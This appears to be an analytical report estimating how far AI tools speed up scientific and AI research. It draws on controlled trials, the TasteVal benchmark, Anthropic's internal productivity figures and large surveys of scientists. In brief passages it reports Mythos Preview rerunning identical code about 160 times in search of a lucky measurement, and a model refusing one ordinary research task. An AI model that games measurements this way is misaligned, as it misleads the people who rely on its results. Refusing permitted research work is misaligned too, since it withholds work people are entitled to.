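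Slow journal publication alone could matter just as much. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days, or about six and a half months, between a paper's posting as a preprint and its publication in a journal. If that delay stayed the same and everything else sped up as in the last row, the project would take 12.6 months and the speedup would fall from 12 to 5.7. One of the eight researchers wrote that the speed of peer review "cannot be changed". But other scientists can read a preprint and build on it long before a journal accepts it, so the delay slows discovery less than it slows publication.

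Hebenstreit and colleagues based their estimates on current research methods and did not consider that simulations could replace experiments or that better choices could make some unnecessary. If half of the experiments in the last row and half of the waiting became unnecessary, the project would take 3.3 months, a speedup of about 22. The eight researchers surveyed estimated how much faster AI could have done the experiments in their own finished projects, but were not asked how many of those experiments they could have skipped.

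## Controlled experiments on AI assistance

People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, even just after using it. METR found this in early 2025, when it timed experienced programmers working with and without AI tools. The trial tested one step of research, writing code, which takes up much of researchers' time in many fields.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor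 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. In terms of step speedup, the developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so a survey of them would have overstated the speedup by about half.

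Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, review and clean up the AI's output (9% of their time) and wait for it (4%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

The choice of outcome also matters. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was expected to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer, they wrote about a quarter more lines per hour worked, so a study that counted lines of code would have reported a gain. Several earlier field studies used measures of this kind and found increases of 14–51%. Other early experiments timed people on artificial tasks. In one, AI cut the time needed to build a simple web server by 56%, but such exercises are common in AI training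 data and require no knowledge of an existing project.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools date from the first half of 2025. The setting was also unfavourable for AI, since the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the developers knew them well. Becker and colleagues note that AI could still have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A scientist writing a short script for a new dataset is probably closer to those cases. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is more worrying for later research, because much of it relies on what users report.

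### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

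METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six. The total time falls from 100 hours to 68, a speedup of 1.47. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no speedup.

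METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Higher pay and shorter experiments might help, but as AI becomes more useful, the people and tasks in trials that require working without it will become less typical.

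METR avoided the problem in a November 2026 pilot by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one on a single task. The gain over working without AI could be larger, but it cannot be calculated from this pilot.

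### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Many forecasts assume that choosing experiments will remain slow after AI takes over coding, and that the compute for running them will remain scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments when compute is limited. It includes eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

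Since everyone has the same coding agent, the test compares human and AI judgment rather than work with and without AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to help design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

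The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so this figure covers seven. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because it matches their best attempt with the model's average over six runs. Each run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

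On these tasks, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as a chip 2.3 times as fast. Better judgment therefore speeds up part of the experimental work, which runs at a fixed speed in the simplest versions of Amdahl's law.

More thinking may also replace some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, for 53% more money. But the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

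### How fast AI's judgment is improving

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that uses its full 40 hours to reach the same 90% has a multiplier of 0.25, while one that reaches 100% has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better score quadruples the multiplier. The faster trend matters to someone who wants today's results sooner, and the slower trend to someone who wants better results from the same budget.

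Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 forecast. This raised the probability that better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because the results assume that the trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems just as quickly.

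They also revisited the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI progress would accelerate by itself. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, improving taste is enough to cause this acceleration for most plausible values of the model's other main parameter. If a third of the money still goes to people, improving taste is not enough once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. AI companies today are probably in the second situation, based on the earlier estimates of their spending.

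### What makes the TasteVal tasks easier than real research

Each TasteVal task has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see the scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

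The tasks are also new, so nobody has yet found the easy improvements. In its work on the "expenditure horizon", METR (2026) instead tests agents on problems that people have already optimised extensively, where the results are easier to relate to practical use. A laboratory working on a mature system is more likely to face such problems.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined existing methods. None of the experts' submissions contained a new component either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. The lack of new components may reflect the limits of what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip, and the result is weak evidence that people are more original than AI.

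The experts did have an advantage in judging whether a result was real. The strongest ones measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Such checks matter more in fields where an experiment takes months, because a false lead can waste a whole round of work.

A researcher who could predict results accurately could skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, much slower progress than a doubling every three months might suggest.

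### Choosing what to study

TasteVal supplies the research problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a decision that comes earlier in research by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

Two tests from November 2026 also found AI weaker at some of the choices that come before an experiment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers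 in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

TASTE and IdeaTaste score models on how well they agree with researchers, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring the results of experiments, but nobody can score the choice of a research question so quickly. So the evidence that AI chooses questions badly is weaker than the evidence that it chooses experiments well.

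AI also does less well on whole pieces of work than on well-defined parts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. AI could still save employees time, since correcting a flawed draft may be faster than starting from scratch.

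### From a timed task to a finished project

An experiment on one task can be used to estimate s, the step speedup, but not p, because the experimenters choose the task and do not observe the rest of the project. The table applies four of the results to the hypothetical 100-week project, which includes 30 weeks of coding and analysis and 35 weeks of experiments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Step | Step speedup | Overall speedup |
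|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | AI tools and no AI | Coding and analysis | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | AI tools and no AI | Coding and analysis | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| METR's November 2026 pilot | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | Coding and analysis | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| TasteVal | Opus 5.5 and the best expert | Experiments | 2.3 | 1.25 |

The last row assumes that the time for experiments falls in proportion to the chip time they use. If TasteVal's faster trend continued for another year, the multiplier would reach about 37, but the overall speedup would rise only from 1.25 to 1.52. In a project of the same length with 70 weeks of experiments instead of 35, today's multiplier of 2.3 would give an overall speedup of 1.65.

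Timed tasks also leave out waiting time. METR's developers reported the time they spent working on each task, including changes after a colleague's review, but not the days they spent waiting for the review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to study the whole process, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of the code needed revision.

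Suppose a team writes 20 code updates a week and its reviewers can handle 22. If AI raises the number written to 30, a trial that timed only the coding would measure a 1.5-fold speedup, but the team could release only 10% more updates. If the AI's code also takes longer to review and the reviewers can handle only 20, output does not rise. Chen and Stratton did not assign the tools at random, so early adopters may have differed from other firms in ways that affected the results. But their study can detect a bottleneck in review, unlike a trial of individual tasks.

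A timed task also doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. METR fixed its tasks before deciding who could use AI, which made the comparison fair but excluded any effect of AI on which tasks people choose. In the second trial, some developers said that agents had led them to attempt different kinds of work. That work could be more valuable than what they would otherwise have done, or it could matter little.

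Counting a laboratory's discoveries would measure AI's effect on discovery more directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, appeared to do this, reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, stating that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the 44% figure is not evidence of what AI can do for a materials laboratory.

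## Reports of speedup inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their whole research process, including the waiting and reviewing that a trial of one task leaves out. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before AI agents, that its research staff think they produce four times as much, and that AI has not doubled the pace of its progress. All three can be true because they measure different things.

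### What Anthropic has reported

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It reported that they used its AI, Claude, in 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

The figures were much larger by the following spring. In the table below, the March and May results and the comparison of code output come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026. The April result comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

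| Date | Question or measure | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Share of work in which staff use Claude, and gain in productivity | 132 | 60% of work, 50% gain |
| March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway | 130 | Median of about 4 times |
| April 2026 | Whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 18 | One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months' work on its supporting software |
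| May 2026 | Share of merged code written by Claude | – | Over 80% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | – | 8 times |

Claude's share of merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The company also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

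According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risk from automated research, in February 2026, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, framing and the granularity of its questions.

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace are far more modest than its survey results. Its safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI has doubled the company's pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI's contribution was below that level. In September, it again found no sustained doubling in the system card for Mythos 5.1, though it warned that its indicators would be slow to show a very recent acceleration.

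### Were staff really four times as productive?

The April system card did not include the wording of the survey question. Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that "productivity" could have several meanings. A fourfold increase could mean that AI is as valuable to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as many staff, which is worth less because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, though some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick.

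Greenblatt thought the first meaning was very unlikely to fit the facts. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If he became convinced that the true factor was four, he would shorten his median estimate of the time until coding is automated from four years to 1.3 years.

The question, as Anthropic later published it, covers the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on regardless. This excludes entirely new kinds of work, but answers can still count extra, less valuable work within familiar projects. People may also judge a new model by the slow tasks it has just shortened and overlook the tasks that now fill their day. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected that the fourfold estimates were too high. Programmers in METR's own 2025 trial had also overestimated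 AI's effect on their speed.

Even accurate answers would not measure how fast the company works, because a team that AI does not help can delay all the others.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes 40 weeks of a 100-week project and becomes four times as fast. It then takes ten weeks, and the project takes 70:

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) = 1.43

The remaining 60 weeks include the time experiments take to run, so this figure already accounts for compute staying the same. If staff also spend five extra weeks checking AI output, the speedup falls to 1.33.

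Anthropic's experience suggests that AI output takes real work to check. One user asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on computer chips, found four factual errors and twice asked it to check its facts, but errors remained. In another case, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, many repeating identical code in search of a lucky measurement. As staff produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as an instance of Amdahl's law. Claude now reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, so automated review can take over only part of the checking.

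Additional code also tends to be less valuable. Suppose a researcher goes from completing ten coding tasks a month to completing 40. If each of the 30 extra tasks is worth a fifth as much as one of the original ten, the total value of the code rises only 1.6 times. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes had some value, but they shouldn't be counted as four years of saved labour, because Anthropic would probably not have paid for four years of this work.

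The figure of 1.43 is too low if extra code can partly substitute for other kinds of work, for example by automating measurements. If coding and other work combine as a geometric mean, and the researcher still spends 40% of the time on coding, progress becomes 4^0.4 = 1.74 times as fast.

### What eight times as much code implies

The eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers write is some evidence of how far this substitution goes. If they kept the same mix of work, code could increase only as fast as everything else. With coding at half of working time, even instant coding would free only enough time to double the other work, so code output could at most double. An eightfold increase means the mix has changed a great deal.

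Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this to estimate how much more valuable research each Anthropic researcher produces. He assumed that coding originally took half of their time, that AI helped only with coding, and that they divide their time sensibly. If a researcher's output is the geometric mean of their coding and their other work, eight times as much code makes them √8 ≈ 2.83 times as productive.

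The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast. The time gained for other work makes them 2.75 times as productive. With an elasticity of 2, coding is only 4.8 times as fast, but researchers spend 83% of their time on it because more code is so useful, and they become 2.91 times as productive.

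The assumptions about the code matter more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for comparable work when they could use AI, about 1.83 times as many by Kwa's estimate (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Adjusting by that factor would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimates fall to between 1.84 and 2.08. He adds that METR's own staff generate a lot of barely useful code and once redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

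Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The starting share is also uncertain, since he chose 50% after asking people what seemed reasonable. With a share of 40%, the unadjusted increase in code would give 2.3 instead of 2.83. The weakest assumption behind his estimate is that people make sensible choices, because they may write code with AI partly for fun.

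### What unchanged compute does to the gain

Kwa and Greenblatt both estimate the productivity of researchers, who still share a limited amount of experiment compute. Greenblatt combines the two as follows:

Progress multiplier = (labour productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, its term is 1. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, and faster researchers do not increase the size of those runs. He therefore multiplies the progress multiplier by two thirds and adds one third to get the speedup in overall AI progress. The table applies his method to four estimates of labour productivity. The last row uses the earlier coding example but treats the 40% as a share of working hours, because treating it as a share of elapsed time would count the wait for experiments twice.

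| Estimate | Labour productivity | Progress multiplier | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey figure, applied to all work | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Greenblatt | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Coding four times as fast, at 40% of working hours | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.14 |

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 is plausible, which would put the multiplier in the first row between 1.5 and 2.6. By his central estimates, overall progress doubles when labour becomes 5.3 times as productive. In the AI Futures Project's model, as he understands it, labour has to become about eight times as productive for the same doubling.

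Anthropic's estimate in April was far more conservative. It believed that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate and asked the company to publish its model or have outsiders review it.

A strong compute bottleneck could explain Anthropic's estimate. In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, making labour 40 times as productive speeds up progress 1.95 times, and making labour four times as productive, as at present, speeds up progress 1.6 times. But a formula like Greenblatt's with a labour exponent of only 0.19 also gives a doubling when labour is 40 times as productive, and it puts the present speedup at just 1.3 times. Without the company's model, outsiders cannot tell which formula it had in mind.

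Greenblatt wants companies to survey employees who understand and have thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity, even if this makes the sample less representative. A good answer would also settle part of a wider dispute, because he and people who expect slower or faster progress than he does would all revise their forecasts.

### Engineering can change before progress does

AI could transform engineering at AI companies well before it can do a researcher's whole job. People would stop writing code, but the tasks that still need a person would keep the overall gain modest. Anthropic in 2026 looks much like this. On a test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Yet Anthropic staff listed taste, verification and managing ambiguous week-long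 tasks among the model's main weaknesses.

A modest speedup while AI does only part of the work is poor evidence that full automation would also bring a modest speedup. If AI does 40% of the work ten times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.56. The speedup rises to 5.3 at 90% of the work and 10 at 100%. Most of the increase comes from automating the last part of the work, although limited compute could still prevent it.

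AI may already be starting to do this remaining work. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what to do next, showing them only the earlier part of the session. A Claude judge, given the session's outcome, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for a model from November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This selection favours AI because the researchers had made a mistake in every case. In 127 other cases where the researchers had made good decisions, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

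### Do outside measures show the acceleration?

If AI had sped up progress several times over, new models should improve noticeably faster than earlier ones did. Mythos Preview at first seemed to show this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, concluded that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the recent period is taken to begin.

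Anthropic did not attribute this jump to AI. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the main advances without significant help from the models of the time. The details are confidential, so the public cannot check this. A larger model could also have produced the same jump without any faster research, since the index does not separate better algorithms from more training compute. Staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed them up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

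Later models did not continue the faster rise. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on Anthropic's index in September 2026, about as far above the trend from before Mythos Preview as other recent models. Anthropic concluded that the jump looked like "a one-time event". But the index is too imprecise to rule out a smaller acceleration. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers about seven months. Comparisons between models may be more precise than this, because errors shared by all the models would partly cancel.

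The length of software tasks that AI can complete is similarly ambiguous evidence. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles roughly every four months, 1.75 times as fast as in an earlier period, when it doubled every seven months. But its own examples do not show an acceleration as AI took over its coding. Its models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they do not support a large recent speedup either.

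Growing resources make these trends hard to interpret. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this raises research effort by a factor of 1.6 a year without any help from AI, and hiring raises it further. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would be a closer measure of the progress multiplier, but outsiders cannot calculate them for models whose training compute is secret.

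Falling returns have the opposite effect. If the easier ideas have run out and progress without AI would have slowed to two thirds of its former pace, a 1.5-times speedup from AI would keep the trend straight. Anthropic believes something like this is happening, since it calls recent models a key factor in *maintaining* its pace. Its warning threshold compares progress with the pace before AI began to accelerate it, while the multiplier compares progress with what would happen now without AI. The multiplier could therefore reach 2 before the company's pace had doubled.

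Release dates are an even poorer measure, because a company can divide the same progress into more frequent releases or withhold its best models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor on 9 November. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one withheld model, Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's engineers had previously solved, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%. But on Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, so even the unreleased model is not evidence of a large hidden acceleration.

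## What usage logs and surveys of scientists show

Between September and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large study of how scientists use its AI. All three combine usage logs, which record what people ask the AI to do, with a survey. They cover far more fields than the trials of programmers or the reports from AI companies, but none measures how many discoveries scientists make.

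Google produced *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It includes an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) has the economist Benjamin Jones among its lead authors. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) follows academics who signed up for a research version of ChatGPT.

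| Study | Usage logs | Scientists surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | About 15 million interactions with Gemini | 637 |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions with Claude and Claude Code | 528 |
| Liao and colleagues | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 |

People who like AI are probably overrepresented in all three companies' samples. Google found its respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). OpenAI's respondents had volunteered for the plan. Anthropic's respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, and its logs cover only consumer subscriptions. Scientists who tried AI and gave up on it are likely to be missing, so the average time savings in these samples are probably higher than for scientists as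 a whole.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic and OpenAI had software sort the conversations into categories, and their researchers worked only with the labels. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic study, describes a test of the company's classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts. The classifier chose the right field for 83% of them and the right task, from a list of 7,262, for 69%. Figures for individual tasks are therefore unreliable. Those for broad categories are more reliable, because Anthropic's main correlations barely changed when it kept only the sessions that the classifier was confident about.

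### What scientists use AI for

Anthropic compared how often scientists use Claude for each kind of task with how much of their research time the task takes. The table shows four of the study's eight categories, with figures from 박 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
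|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The surveyed scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering. Scientists use Claude for both much less than the share of time spent on them would predict. Anthropic points out that data gathering often involves physical work, and that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier assigned to another task. Some scientists also prefer to come up with their own ideas, or think AI is not good at generating them.

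Researchers use AI most for the tasks it is most capable of doing. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could do each task in theory. Tasks rated in the top fifth make up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share in Claude Code. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, hardly appears. The same pattern holds across fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. Chemistry and medicine each have a smaller share of sessions than of researchers.

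If everything except data gathering became instant, research would take 28.6% of its former working time, a speedup of 3.5. The maximum speedup is probably higher in fields that collect their data online, where AI can do much of the collecting, and lower in fields that rely on experiments. The time shares are estimates from SciNet, a dataset of research tasks that one of Anthropic's lead authors and a colleague built with the help of a language model. Shares of sessions cannot replace shares of time in Amdahl's formula, because a session may be anything from a two-minute edit to a whole day's analysis.

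OpenAI used different categories. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. OpenAI also found that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop ideas. This can be consistent with the low share in Anthropic's data because OpenAI counted anyone who sent at least three such messages, and the scientists sent about 320 messages each on average. A scientist could therefore be counted even if only about 1% of their messages were about developing ideas.

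These scientists still supplied most of the questions. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, they asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, in 35% they gave it a specific problem to work on, and in 23% they asked it to propose a research question. A better choice of question can save whole rounds of experiments, so this small part of AI use could matter more than its share of messages suggests. The logs don't show whether the ideas were any good.

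Chatbot logs also leave out specialised models. The scientists in Google's survey used these about as often as coding assistants. They used them mainly for prediction, simulation and generating data, and used general chatbots for analysis, code and manuscripts. Specialised models are more likely to replace an experiment. For example, a biologist can use a predicted protein structure instead of determining one in the laboratory. So a study of chatbot logs alone could miss some of AI's effect on the slow steps.

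### How much time they think they save

The scientists in Google's survey reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If someone's work used to take 45 hours and now takes 38, the speedup is 45/38, or about 1.18. But most of the saved time goes back into research, so respondents may have meant that they still work 45 hours and now do what would once have taken 52. The speedup would then be 52/45, or about 1.16.

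OpenAI's respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI, for work of the same quality. They thought that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). If the factor of 1.9 applied to a whole 45-hour week, the same work would take 24 hours, a saving three times as large as the one in Google's survey.

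The two surveys are compatible if the factor of 1.9 applies only to the tasks that scientists do with AI. If those tasks originally filled a third of the week, the overall speedup is

S = 1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/1.9) = 1.19

This is close to Google's figure. The difference could also come from who was sampled, since OpenAI's respondents had applied for a research plan.

Both figures rely on people's impressions of their own speed. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by about half, and an error of the same size would reduce 1.9 to about 1.3. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts OpenAI's estimate for this reason and thinks AI enthusiasts are especially poor judges of their own productivity. But AI has improved a great deal since METR's trial, and the trial's setting was unfavourable to AI.

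The effect on research could be larger than 1.18 if the saved hours come from other duties. SciNet puts teaching, reviewing and other non-research work at 63.4% of researchers' time, which leaves about 16.5 hours for research in a 45-hour week. Spending the seven saved hours on research would increase research time by 42%, even if the research went no faster. The increase would be smaller for people in full-time research posts, who have fewer other duties.

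These are all working hours, so the elapsed time of each project may fall by less.

### Checking the output

Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its output. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led Google's study, told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If respondents had not already subtracted checking time, someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking gains only 5.25 hours. This lowers the speedup in a 45-hour week from 1.18 to 1.13.

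In OpenAI's survey, about 45% of respondents said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. Liao and colleagues used logs, which are more direct evidence, and found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. They did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. These follow-ups are a poor measure of the total time spent checking, because a request for clarification may not be a check, and the logs don't show when a scientist looks up a reference or reruns the code elsewhere.

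Checking also differs by field. A mathematician can read a proof, but a biologist may have to test a prediction in living cells. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, says that scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Some of that time is ordinary research, since the biologist would have had to test a human colleague's prediction too. Checking takes extra time only when the AI's prediction is worse than the one it replaced or when there are more predictions to test.

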